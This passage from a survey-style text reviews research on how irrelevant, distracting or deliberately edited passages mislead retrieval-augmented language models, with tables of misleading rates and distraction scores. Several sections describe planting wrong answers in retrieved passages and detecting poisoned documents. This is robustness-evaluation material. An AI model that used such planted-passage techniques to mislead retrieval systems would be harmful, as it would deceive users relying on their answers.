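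| Format, at 3:1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, PopQA | Llama2-7B, PopQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo, EntityQuestions | Llama2-7B, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 5.5% | 42.4% | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| True or false | 3.3% | 20.4% | 2.9% | 14.0% |
| Free-form | 2.7% | 14.1% | 0.6% | 4.7% |

Multiple choice gave the highest ratio in three of the four columns. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 Turbo on EntityQuestions, the model accepted the false statement more often than it chose the wrong option. Free-form answers gave the lowest ratio in all four, and for Llama2-7B the multiple-choice ratio was three to six times the free-form ratio.

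Listing the wrong answer as an option inflates the ratio in several ways. The prompt repeats the name mentioned in the irrelevant passages and presents it as a serious candidate. The list also leaves only two alternatives, the memory answer and "I'm not sure". A model that weakly favors Baltimore only has to choose a letter, whereas in free text it would have to produce the name without seeing it listed. In free text, the model can also make errors that no passage suggested, and MR does not count those.

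Guessing would also affect the formats differently. A model that picked at random would choose the irrelevant option a third of the time in multiple choice and reply "true" half the time in true-or-false questions, but it would almost never give the wrong name in free text. Llama2-7B was clearly not guessing on every question, since its multiple-choice MR with one irrelevant and one supporting passage was 11.8%, well below a third. But some of its 42.4% at 3:1 could be guesses on questions where the passages did not determine its answer.

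In the true-or-false format, a model can also answer neither true nor false. For the question about the screenwriter of *The Man*, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it lacked the information to decide whether Gore Vidal wrote the film, and that the passages connected him only with another film, *The Best Man*.

The smallest free-form ratios are uncertain because of how the replies were scored. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched each free-form reply to one of the three options, and its choice agreed with the majority verdict of three human judges in 97% of 300 cases. The 3% error rate is higher than both of GPT-3.5 Turbo's own free-form ratios, 2.7% and 0.6%. Most of the errors may not involve the irrelevant answer, but small differences between ratios this low are weak evidence. The drop for Llama2-7B from 42.4% to 14.1% is too large for such errors to explain.

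Most people who use a retrieval system ask open questions, so the free-form results come closest to ordinary use, but they cover only the 3:1 setting. It is unknown how often GPT-3.5 Turbo would have named Baltimore in its own words when given a related passage and no supporting text. The multiple-choice figure of 22.5% probably overstates that rate.

### From constructed passages to ordinary use

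MR gives the chance of a switch when the prompt contains a certain kind of passage. The harm to a working system also depends on how often retrieval returns such passages, which can be measured only in tests with real search results, not in experiments that construct their passages. If, hypothetically, retrieval returned a related passage but no evidence for 5% of questions, then at an MR of 22.5%, about 1.1% of all questions would end in a switch. If that share were 40%, the figure would be 9%.

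Every question in PopQA and EntityQuestions also asks for a single fact about a named person, place or work, and another name of the same kind makes a plausible wrong answer. A request to summarise a contract or explain a fault in a machine has no such ready-made wrong answer, and it is not obvious how MR would apply to it.

The ratio also doesn't apply when a model has no answer in memory. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) studied chemistry questions that require up to four linked facts. They removed the questions that models could answer without passages, so the models had no earlier answer to abandon on the rest. Distraction instead occurs when a model fixes on an irrelevant fact and continues reasoning from it, which they call a distractor latch.

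### Later versions of the ratio

Later researchers also compared answers with and without added text, but they counted something different. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) uses an answer change rate, the share of questions for which adding irrelevant text changes the answer in any way. The rate was 38.3% for Llama-3 and 48.0% for a model from Mistral. Accuracy changed little, so many of the changes must have offset one another or replaced one wrong answer with another.

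The answer change rate normally exceeds MR because it also counts changes to "not sure", to the right answer and to errors that did not come from the irrelevant text. In the earlier invented example, the model changed its memory answer on 80 of the 200 questions, so its answer change rate would be 40%, compared with an MR of 15%.

Zhang and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, so they could also detect partial harm, such as a fall in the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 60%. MR could easily miss such a fall, because the one answer it records may stay the same.

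The closest recent relative of MR is the "misleading rate", which Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, also abbreviate as MR. They first ask each question without passages and keep only those that the model answers correctly. They then supply a passage in which one edited statement supports a planted wrong answer, and compute

misleading rate = 100 × n(correct → planted) / n(correct without passages).

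Here n(correct → planted) is the number of questions on which the model switches from the correct answer to the planted one. In the invented example, the model replaced 18 of its 110 correct memory answers with the planted wrong answer, so the misleading rate would be 16.4%. Unlike Wu's ratio, the misleading rate excludes switches from one wrong answer to another.

The edited passages support the planted answer outright, which makes them false rather than irrelevant, so the rates are probably higher than irrelevant passages would produce in the same models. Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested 15 systems under two instructions. The permissive instruction allows a model to override the documents with its own knowledge, while the strict one requires it to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seem mistaken. In one case, with the same edited passage in both prompts, a model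 kept its correct answer, *Tomb Raider*, under the permissive instruction but changed it to *Uncharted* under the strict one.

The table gives the rates for five of the systems on TriviaQA-RC, a set of trivia questions with short free-form answers. Each rate is an average over three positions of the planted answer in the passage.

| System | Permissive instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
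| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 5.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 10.4% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| Search-R1 (2025) | 41.3% | 49.6% |

The newest commercial models followed the planted answers least often, but they still followed some. Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine, followed them most often. The difference between GPT-5.6's 8.3% and GPT-4 Turbo's 15.0% in Wu's test is not a reliable measure of progress, because the two tests used different passages, question formats and ways of choosing questions.

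Even within *RAG-Stress*, each system's rate covers a different set of questions. Of 1,000 medical exam questions in English, GPT-5.6 answered 912 correctly without passages and Llama-3-8B answered 583, so Llama-3-8B's rate leaves out many questions that only GPT-5.6 could answer.

Averaged over the systems, the wording of the instruction changed the results by 10.9 to 13.5 points on each of three question sets. Wu's prompt, which let models use their own knowledge, is closer to the permissive instruction, so a stricter prompt might have produced higher ratios in 2024 as well. The position of the planted answer also mattered, though less consistently. In a check on 300 questions with two models, rates under the strict instruction were about 10 points higher when the planted answer was near the end of the passage than when it was in the middle.

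Zhou, Chen and colleagues ran a separate test to see whether a strict instruction could still be worthwhile because it helps models correct their own mistakes when the documents are right. They used 500 questions and two 8-billion-parameter models. The strict instruction raised the adoption of planted answers by 14.0 points in one model and 9.7 in the other. With unedited passages, it did not clearly increase the share of earlier mistakes that the models corrected.

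## Scoring how distracting a single passage is

The distracting effect (DE), which Amiraz and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how much one passage distracts one model on one question. The prompt contains only the question, an irrelevant passage and an instruction to abstain if the passage doesn't contain the answer. DE is the probability that the model answers anyway. The misrepresentation ratio summarises a model's behaviour over thousands of questions, so it can't be used to identify the harmful passage among ten search results.

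Amiraz and colleagues computed the score for seven open models released in 2024: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta; Qwen-2.5-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba; and Falcon-3-3B and Falcon-3-7B from the Technology Innovation Institute. The 4,700 questions came from four question sets: PopQA, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and Natural Questions, the last of which consists of real Google searches.

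### The prompt and the formula

The prompt contains one passage and the question. The model must answer from the passage without using its own knowledge, or reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. For a question q and an irrelevant passage p,

DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A score of 0 means that the model is certain to abstain, and a score of 1 means that it is certain to answer.

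Computing the score does not require generating text. Before each token of a reply, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Amiraz and colleagues put "NO-RESPONSE" in the prompt where the answer would go, run the model over the whole text once, and record the probability it assigned to the first token of "NO-RESPONSE". The model predicts each token only from the text before it, so the inserted text does not affect that probability. If the probability is 0.9, DE is 0.1. However, a model that would decline in other words, such as "The passage does not give his birthplace", is scored as if it had answered.

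There are two other ways to measure how distracting a passage is. Wu and colleagues compared the model's answers with and without the passage, which requires a record of what the model knows. Another method is to add the passage to a prompt that already contains the evidence and check whether the answer changes, which requires a gold passage for every question. DE requires neither of these, nor a stronger model as a judge.

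However, a model that has memorised that Erving was born in New York City may give that answer despite the instruction not to use memory, which raises DE for reasons unrelated to the passage. Amiraz and colleagues therefore interpret DE as a ranking of passages for the same question. They argue that memory would affect all of a question's passages similarly and so leave their order intact. This is plausible, but a passage about Erving's childhood might prompt the memorised answer more readily than one about Baltimore's history. The argument also doesn't cover averages over different questions or fixed cut-offs such as 0.8, and the paper uses both.

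### Finding and writing candidate passages

The simplest source of distracting passages is an ordinary search. Amiraz and colleagues searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with a dense retriever, with and without a reranker, and took the highest-ranked irrelevant passage. They also devised *answer-skewed retrieval*, which looks for passages close to the question but far from its answer. It subtracts the embedding of the correct answer a from that of the question:

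E(q, a) = E_Q(q) − λE_D(a).

E_Q is the encoder for questions, E_D is the encoder for documents, and λ sets the strength of the subtraction. The dot product of this new embedding with a passage d is the passage's usual score minus a penalty for resembling the answer:

E_Q(q)·E_D(d) − λ E_D(a)·E_D(d).

Suppose λ = 1 and one passage scores 0.85 against the Erving question and 0.80 against "New York City", while another scores 0.80 and 0.70 (these numbers are invented). An ordinary search ranks the first passage higher. The skewed search gives the first passage 0.05 and the second 0.10, so it ranks the second higher.

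Amiraz and colleagues set λ to 1 after a trial on 700 questions. At 0.5, the search returned almost the same passages as ordinary search. At 2, the results drifted off topic, and their average DE was only 0.08.

Small collections may hold no distracting passage for a question, and the researchers also wanted varied material for training models to resist distraction. They therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, write four types of passage. Amiraz and colleagues illustrate them on a poster with the question of how long the Amazon is, to which the reference answer is 6,400 km:

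- A *related topic* passage gives a true fact about something similar, such as the Nile's length of 6,650 km.
- A *hypothetical* passage describes other circumstances, real or imagined, in which the answer would differ. In the distant past, the Amazon was no longer than 500 km.
- A *negation* mentions a wrong answer and marks it as wrong: someone mistakenly wrote that the river is 8,000 km long.
- A *modal statement* presents a wrong answer as uncertain: someone estimates the length at 5,100 km.

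Amiraz and colleagues then filtered every candidate passage, whether retrieved or written. They discarded a passage if it contained the text of the correct answer, or if an entailment model found that it implied "the answer to [the question] is [the answer]". The entailment check catches passages that give the answer in different words. The filter relies on the answers listed in the dataset, so when an ambiguous question has several valid answers, a passage with an unlisted one can pass as irrelevant. The filter also doesn't remove passages that assert a wrong answer.

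### Which passages score highest

Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results had a higher distracting effect (DE) than those further down, for every retrieval method and all seven models. Reranking raised the average DE of the irrelevant passages in roughly the top five positions. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant passage reaches the top because the retriever wrongly scores it as relevant, and that a passage the reranker also scores as relevant is even more likely to mislead the model that answers.

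One retrieved passage scored 1.0 on all seven models. The question was when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the correct answer was April 2005. According to the passage, episodes with a different English dub aired there from 29 September 2007. Llama-3.2-3B still gave the 2007 date when the prompt also included the gold passage. A person with only the distracting passage might reasonably give the same answer, since it doesn't mention an earlier broadcast.

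Highly distracting passages are common in ordinary search results. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen-2.5-7B to score the results of several search systems. With dense retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one passage with a DE above 0.8 in the top ten. The systems that found more gold passages also returned more distracting ones. Reranking still improved accuracy when the prompt held the top five results in order. It raised Qwen's accuracy from 51.2% to 59.3% with a keyword retriever, and from 68.0% to 68.5% with a dense one.

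Amiraz and colleagues compared the eight ways of obtaining a passage by taking one passage per method for each question and checking which had the highest DE. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where differences below 0.01 are ties.

| Method | Highest DE, including ties | Highest DE, no tie |
|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval with reranking | 52.0% | 8.1% |
| Standard retrieval | 41.3% | 4.4% |
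| Answer-skewed retrieval with reranking | 35.1% | 2.7% |
| Negation | 27.2% | 9.3% |
| Modal statement | 24.3% | 9.1% |
| Answer-skewed retrieval | 21.5% | 2.1% |
| Hypothetical | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| Related topic | 12.4% | 3.6% |

For about 48% of questions, some other method produced a more distracting passage than reranked retrieval. Most of the 52% in the first row are ties, which are frequent because many scores are close to 1 and the retrieval methods probably often return the same passage. Negations and modal statements were the sole winner slightly more often than reranked retrieval. *Beyond Relevance* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues) gives separate figures for Natural Questions, where the gap was wider, with reranked retrieval the sole winner on 5.5% of questions and negation on 10.4%.

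The related-topic passages, which score low, differ from the related passages that Wu found most harmful. Wu's passages link Erving himself to Baltimore, while a related-topic passage gives the length of the Nile and no wrong figure for the Amazon. Being on the subject seems to matter less than containing a possible answer, even one presented as false.

### Do different models agree?

If each model were distracted by different passages, an operator would have to rescore passages after every change of model. Amiraz and colleagues compared the scores from each pair of models using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they have no consistent relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.47, for Falcon-3-3B and Llama-3.3-70B, to 0.76, for the two smaller Llama models. They conclude that distraction is largely an intrinsic property of the passage.

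That conclusion is rather strong for correlations of this size, which allow large differences between models on individual passages. For example, a passage about 1950s airbag patents, retrieved for a question about when the first airbag was put in a car, scored 0.95 on Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.00 on Qwen-2.5-7B. It is also unclear whether the correlations compare passages within each question or pool passages from all questions. If they pool them, part of the agreement could come from questions that every model tends to answer regardless of the passage.

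Falcon-3-3B often did not follow the instruction to abstain, so its scores cluster near 1. This, rather than anything about the passages, is probably why it lowers the agreement. In all three families, the 3-billion-parameter model was easier to distract than the larger ones.

### Harm beside the gold passage

DE is measured with no evidence in the prompt. To test whether it also predicts harm when the answer is present, Amiraz and colleagues paired each Natural Questions item's gold passage with one irrelevant passage. They called the irrelevant passage *weak* if its DE was below 0.2 and *hard* if it was above 0.8. For Llama-3.1-8B, 72% of scores fell in these two ranges. Each result is averaged over both passage orders.

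| Model (all 2024) | Gold only | Gold and weak | Gold and hard | Points lost to the hard passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
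| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 |

Adding a hard passage beside the gold passage lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 percentage points. A weak one lowered it by a point or less for the two largest Llama models, but by 5.4 points for Qwen-2.5-3B. This is the best evidence for DE, because it was computed without the gold passage and still separated passages that do much harm beside it from those that do little. The size of the drop is less certain, because a passage with a valid but unlisted answer would probably get a high DE, and a model that gave this answer would be marked wrong.

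In the paper's main example, the question is which film features Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again". The gold passage says that Nelson wrote it for *Honeysuckle Rose*. The hard passage, written as a modal statement, says many people believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, then calls this a misconception. With both passages in the prompt, Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When a related-topic passage about other Nelson songs in other films replaced the hard one, the model answered correctly.

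The DE of the *Smokey* passage ranged from 1.0 for Falcon-3-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B to 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. It was 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the passage is hard only for the three smallest models. The related-topic passage scored below 0.04 on six of the models, but it scored 0.34 on Falcon-3-3B, the model in the example, which is too high to count as weak. The example also shows that the generated types are only loosely separated, since a passage that calls a claim a misconception is closer to a negation than to a modal statement.

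### From one passage to a list of results

Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, built DE into a score for a whole list of search results. They compute the probability of answering for every passage, with a plus sign if the passage is relevant and a minus sign if it is not. For k passages with signed values u,

UDCG = σ( (1/k) Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) Σ u⁻ ),

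where u⁺ and u⁻ are the positive and negative values and σ is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers set γ to 1/3, so a fully distracting passage cancels a third of the credit for a gold passage that the model is certain to use.

For six models, including Gemma-3-4B from 2025 and three Llama models from 2024, this score predicted answer quality better than standard search metrics, which treat all irrelevant passages alike. The distraction term contributed only part of the gain. On Natural Questions, removing it lowered the score's rank correlation with answer quality from 0.611 to 0.599 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.605 to 0.553 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

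Trappolini and colleagues also put one relevant passage among four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5.1 to 9.1 points lower when the four were hard than when they were weak. With a single irrelevant passage, the gap was 4.9 to 8.2 points. These results give little sign that the harm multiplies with the number of hard passages, although the two tests used different grading and some different models.

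Choosing passages by DE reduced wrong answers more than it increased correct ones. For each question, the researchers used relevance labels to pick five of 25 retrieved passages, taking relevant ones first and filling any remaining places with the irrelevant passages that had the lowest DE. Compared with filling those places by search rank, this cut Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0% and raised its correct answers from 78.4% to 80.2%. Part of the drop in wrong answers was to be expected, because the selection favours passages on which the same model abstains, and the test prompt also told it to abstain when the evidence was missing.

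### Where DE and MR disagree

Suppose a model knows Erving's birthplace and tends to ignore the instruction to abstain. Given the passage about his memorable game in Baltimore, it replies "New York City" with probability 0.90, "Baltimore" with probability 0.05 and "NO-RESPONSE" with probability 0.05. The passage's DE is 0.95, which makes it hard. In Wu's multiple-choice test, the model would most likely choose New York City, which would add nothing to its MR.

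The two measures part ways because DE adds up three outcomes:

DE = P(correct answer) + P(answer suggested by the passage) + P(other error).

MR counts only answers suggested by the passage. A comparison with an unrelated passage for the same question would show how much of the score comes from the model answering from memory or not following instructions, but Amiraz and colleagues report no such baseline.

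The measures can also disagree in the other direction. A model that follows the strict DE prompt and abstains might still choose Baltimore when another prompt allows it to use its own knowledge and lists the city as an option.

### Denied, hedged and asserted answers

Three of the four types of generated passage mention a wrong answer on purpose. If the passage clearly denies that answer, as in the *Smokey* example, a model that repeats it has misread the text. Other cases are less clear. One negation passage, written for the question of who started the poem "Roses are red, violets are blue", rejects Shakespeare, Byron and Chaucer as the source. But it also says that the earliest romantic verses comparing flowers came from French poetry, particularly the works of Pierre de Ronsard. Llama-3.1-8B, for which the passage had a DE of 0.98, answered Ronsard instead of the reference answer, Edmund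 Spenser. The model followed a statement that supports a wrong answer, so the passage is closer to false than to irrelevant.

Models abstain much less often when a retrieved passage supports a wrong answer than when the passages are merely irrelevant. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, with instructions to abstain if the context was insufficient. The models answered at most 3% of questions when all five passages were retrieved hard negatives. When one of the five had been edited to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. A high DE for a false passage may therefore mean only that the model followed its instructions and answered from the document.

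The 3% is also hard to reconcile with the many high scores that Cuconasu and colleagues found in 2025 for retrieved passages on Qwen-2.5-7B. Setiawan used a different retriever, five passages instead of one, and a reply format with a separate field for "answer" or "abstain". Any of these differences could explain the gap. Until someone tests them separately, it is safest to use a cut-off such as 0.8 only with the prompt that produced the scores.

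### Passages in company

A passage may be more or less distracting among other passages than it is alone. Cuconasu and colleagues put a hard passage among weak ones and computed DE for the whole set. Qwen-2.5-7B answered with a probability of 36% to 44% when the hard passage was at the beginning or end, and 28% to 34% when it was in the middle. The same kind of passage scores above 80% alone, so the weak passages evidently made the model more likely to abstain.

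Distraction can also be harder to detect when several documents are shown together. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), GPT-4o classified whether another document negated a gold document, conflicted with it or was neutral. It was almost always right when it saw only those two documents, but its accuracy fell significantly when it saw all five at once.

For this reason, *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) defines a distracting passage by its effect in the full prompt, even if the model answers correctly when given that passage alone. DE cannot cover such a case because it applies only to irrelevant passages. The influence score in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) also starts from the complete set and estimates how much each document affected the final answer. A poisoned document received the highest score in 86% of test cases. But a gold passage should also have a strong influence,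 so a high score alone does not indicate harm.

DE also requires access to the model's output probabilities, and Trappolini and colleagues point out that some commercial services do not provide them. An operator could instead send the same prompt many times and count the abstentions, but this requires generating text, which reading the probabilities avoids. With 20 replies and a true DE of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.11, so the estimate is precise enough to tell a hard passage from a weak one but not to rank passages with similar scores.

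## Random passages, related passages and sheer length

An irrelevant passage adds its own subject matter to a prompt and also makes the prompt longer. If the subject matter causes the harm, an operator should remove the passages that resemble the question without answering it, but if the length does, removing any passage without the answer should help about equally. To tell these effects apart, researchers have replaced related passages with random ones of similar length and have lengthened prompts with uninformative filler.

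### The claim that random passages help

In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues reported that related passages lowered accuracy while random ones could raise it by up to about 35%. The best results came from retrieving three to five passages and filling the rest of the prompt with random ones.

The experiment used four small models from 2023: Llama2-7B, MPT-7B, Falcon-7B and Phi-2. To save memory, the models' parameters were coarsely rounded to 4-bit precision, and every answer was cut off after 15 tokens. An answer counted as correct if it contained one of the accepted answers. For each of 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, the prompt held the gold passage and a varying number of others. The related passages were Contriever's highest-ranked results that lacked the answer, and the random ones came from anywhere in the Wikipedia collection. Both kinds were about 100 words long, so they lengthened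 the prompt by similar amounts. For the results in the table, the gold passage came last, right before the question.

| Model (all 2023) | Gold only | 1 related | 8 related | 1 random | 8 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 56.4% | 42.8% | 37.5% | 48.6% | 56.1% |
| MPT-7B | 21.5% | 17.9% | 19.4% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| Phi-2 | 44.4% | 42.3% | 34.2% | 45.9% | 42.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 43.3% | 36.0% | 24.2% | 40.9% | 37.0% |

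With eight added passages, every model was 8 to 19 points more accurate when the passages were random than when they were related. Llama2's accuracy was 1.5 to 2 points lower with related passages from ADORE, a better retriever trained on hard negatives, than with those from Contriever.

The evidence that adding random passages improves on the gold passage alone is much weaker. MPT's accuracy clearly rose. Llama2 lost almost 8 points with one random passage, needed at least 12 for a significant gain, and peaked at 58.6% with 14. Phi-2 gained a little from one or two and then got worse, and Falcon lost accuracy at every number tested. Passage order also mattered. Llama2 answered only 31.1% of questions correctly when the gold passage came first and eight random ones separated it from the question.

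The 35% comes from a different test, in which the prompt held search results that might not include the answer. Given the top four results from the Contriever retriever, Llama2 answered 18.7% of 2,889 questions correctly. Placing fifteen random passages before those results raised accuracy to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or 35% of the low starting value. With a keyword retriever, the same combination raised accuracy by 9 points. Adding one random passage to a single search result lowered accuracy, from 16.2% to 13.1% with Contriever.

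Posts from Reddit and strings of random words worked at least as well as Wikipedia text, so the content of the random passages cannot have helped with the questions. In the *Millennium Falcon* example, the model answered correctly once passages about the novelist Richard Yates and the version history of Android came before the gold passage. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that the extra text might prevent a breakdown in the model's attention, but they left the explanation open.

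### Seven types of noise

*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, also from 2024, extended the comparison to seven types of noise. Six are in the passages: off-topic text, related text without the answer, factual errors, spelling errors, links or code mixed into the text, and strings of random words. The seventh is a false premise in the question, such as asking which country hosted the 1980 football World Cup, although no World Cup was held that year.

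Each multiple-choice question offered the correct answer, two wrong answers and "Uncertain". The gold passage was in the middle of the list of passages. The table gives the average accuracy of two 2024 models over seven question sets, and the change in percentage points when one type of noise was added alongside the gold passage.

| Added to the gold passage | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
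| Nothing | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| Factual errors | −41.0 | −52.5 |
| Spelling errors | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Related text without the answer | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| Off-topic text | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Links or code | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Random words | +3.3 | +1.7 |

Related text again lowered scores more than off-topic text, but only by about 3 points. Text with factual errors caused a many times larger loss.

On one of the question sets, random words raised the scores of all eight models tested, by an average of 7.5 points. Most of that average comes from Llama2-13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven models gained between 0.7 and 3.7 points, or 2.4 on average. The questions had four options, so 29.3% is close to guessing, even though the prompt contained the answer. Llama2-13B was probably failing to reply in a usable form, and the random words may have changed the form of its replies more than its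 understanding.

The researchers proposed that noise leads to more standardised answers and clearer reasoning. They compared 100 pairs of outputs per question set by hand. On average, the output with noise had the better format in 26 pairs, compared with 23 for the output without it, and clearer reasoning in 37 pairs, compared with 31. These small differences only weakly support the explanation.

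### Truncated and malformed answers

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, traced much of the apparent benefit to how the original experiment collected its answers. Before changing the settings, they repeated the experiment and got the same pattern. With the gold passage nearest the question, adding 14 random passages raised Llama2's score from 56.5% to 58.7%, and adding six raised MPT's from 18.1% to 26.8%.

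Three features of the original prompt could cause errors unrelated to the passages. The prompt was plain text, without the chat template, the fixed markers that a chat model learns in training to expect around each message. The instruction asked for at most five tokens and let the model reply "NO-RES" instead of answering. The 15-token limit cut off any model that began with an introduction. When asked where the surname Mora comes from, one model used up its tokens stating which document contained the answer. When asked who the Yellow Rose of Texas is named after, it answered "Emily Morgan", then added "NO-RES". The gold passage lists Emily Morgan as another name for Emily D. West, but the scoring accepted only "Emily D. West".

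Given only the gold passage, Llama3-8B mostly produced a blank to fill in, a row of underscores followed by a copy of the instruction. Such placeholders appeared in 73.6% of its outputs, and 98.5% of the outputs that contained them were wrong. With random passages in the prompt, it usually answered normally, so its accuracy rose from 14.6% with none to 68.7% with 12. This increase doesn't show that noise improved the model's ability to read a passage.

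The next table compares the original prompt with a revised setup that uses the chat template, allows 100 tokens, and drops the five-token request and the "NO-RES" option. All models ran at 16-bit precision.

| Model | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random | Revised setup, gold only | Revised setup, 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B (2023) | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
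| Llama3-8B (2024) | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3-7B (2024) | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

In the revised setup, adding 14 random passages lowered every model's accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Even with the original prompt, the three non-Llama models were most accurate with the gold passage alone.

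The intermediate steps show how strongly the form of the answer can distort such a comparison. Mazuryk and colleagues first added the chat template and kept the 15-token limit. Adding 14 random passages to the gold passage then appeared to help Llama2, whose score rose from 9.1% to 22.9%, and to hurt Llama3, whose score fell from 67.5% to 35.2%. Cut-off replies were the main problem for both models. With a 100-token limit, Llama3 scored 77.7% on the gold passage alone and 80.8% with the random passages added, but Llama2 still appeared to gain, from 54.7% to 68.9%. Just over half of Llama2's wrong answers to the gold-only prompt contained "NO-RES". Llama2's gain disappeared only when the instruction changed as well.

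With another instruction, which asked for a short answer and told the model to say if it was unsure, adding 14 random passages raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered Llama2's by 5. Changes of this size depend as much on the prompt as on the passages.

In their reproduction, Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that the coarse 4-bit rounding did not cause the effect. Their MPT results support this, since the model's score still rose from 17.5% to 28.1% with six random passages at 16-bit precision. But with 14 passages, Llama2's score fell from 60.9% to 53.6% in one set of 16-bit runs and stayed at about 61% in another. Neither set shows the original gain, so the rounding may have contributed to it.

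Longer answers also have more room to mention an accepted answer in passing, which probably accounts for part of the higher accuracy at 100 tokens. The newer models were given only random passages beside the gold one. Mazuryk and colleagues did not retest related passages under the revised settings, or the mixture of search results and random text behind the 35% figure. Still, the gains they did retest mostly made up for a faulty baseline. An operator who sees accuracy improve after adding random passages should read the raw answers before adding more.

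### Fixed length, different content

In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents without changing the length of the prompt. They used 2,417 questions that each require two to four facts from separate Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question came with 20 paragraphs, most of them on related subjects but without any of the needed facts. The researchers removed these irrelevant paragraphs step by step and kept the length constant by extending the remaining paragraphs with the text around them in their original articles. The supporting facts stayed at about the same positions in the prompt.

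Among model families released in 2024, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, though their smaller versions improved less. Qwen2 scored about the same however many documents it was given. Length alone can't explain the difference, because the total length of the text stayed the same. Twenty excerpts from different articles seem harder to handle than a few long ones, perhaps because they mention more people and places that could be mistaken for the answer.

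When Levy and colleagues replaced the related paragraphs with random ones, the larger models improved as the number of documents grew. The prompt length was fixed, so each added random paragraph displaced extra text from the other articles, including those that held the supporting facts. The result is evidence that unrelated text does less harm than unhelpful text from the right article, but it doesn't show that lengthening a prompt with random text improves the answers. The models did significantly better with only the supporting paragraphs than in the main tests.

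The most direct comparison on newer models is *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026). It used 270 questions about 85 long documents, such as reports, manuals and academic papers. Each prompt contained the document with the answer, either alone or with two or four related or random documents of 10 to 40 pages each. The related documents came from searches based on the original document. A language model screened them for leaked answers, and a person checked the result. The random documents were the related documents of other questions, so both kinds were collected the same way and had similar lengths. Models were told to answer only from the documents or to reply that the question was not answerable, and another language model graded the answers.

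| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini (2025) | gemini-3.5-flash (2026) | grok-4.3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source alone | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and 2 related | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and 2 random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and 4 related | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Source and 4 random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

Two related documents lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by 3.0 points more than two random ones did, and four related documents lowered it by 4.1 points more than four random ones. The difference is significant when the two sizes are pooled (p = 0.016 in a paired test). The other two models each did better with related documents than with random ones at one of the two sizes, gemini-3.5-flash with four documents and grok-4.3 with two.

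The gaps for gpt-5-mini are only 8 and 11 questions out of 270, and the reversals are about 4 and 2. Each figure comes from a single run, so some answers would change on a repeat. The prompts with related documents were also longer in characters, by 11% with two documents and 6% with four. Correcting the p-value for testing three models raises it to just under 0.05. Averaged over the six comparisons in the table, related documents lowered scores by 1.4 points more than random ones.

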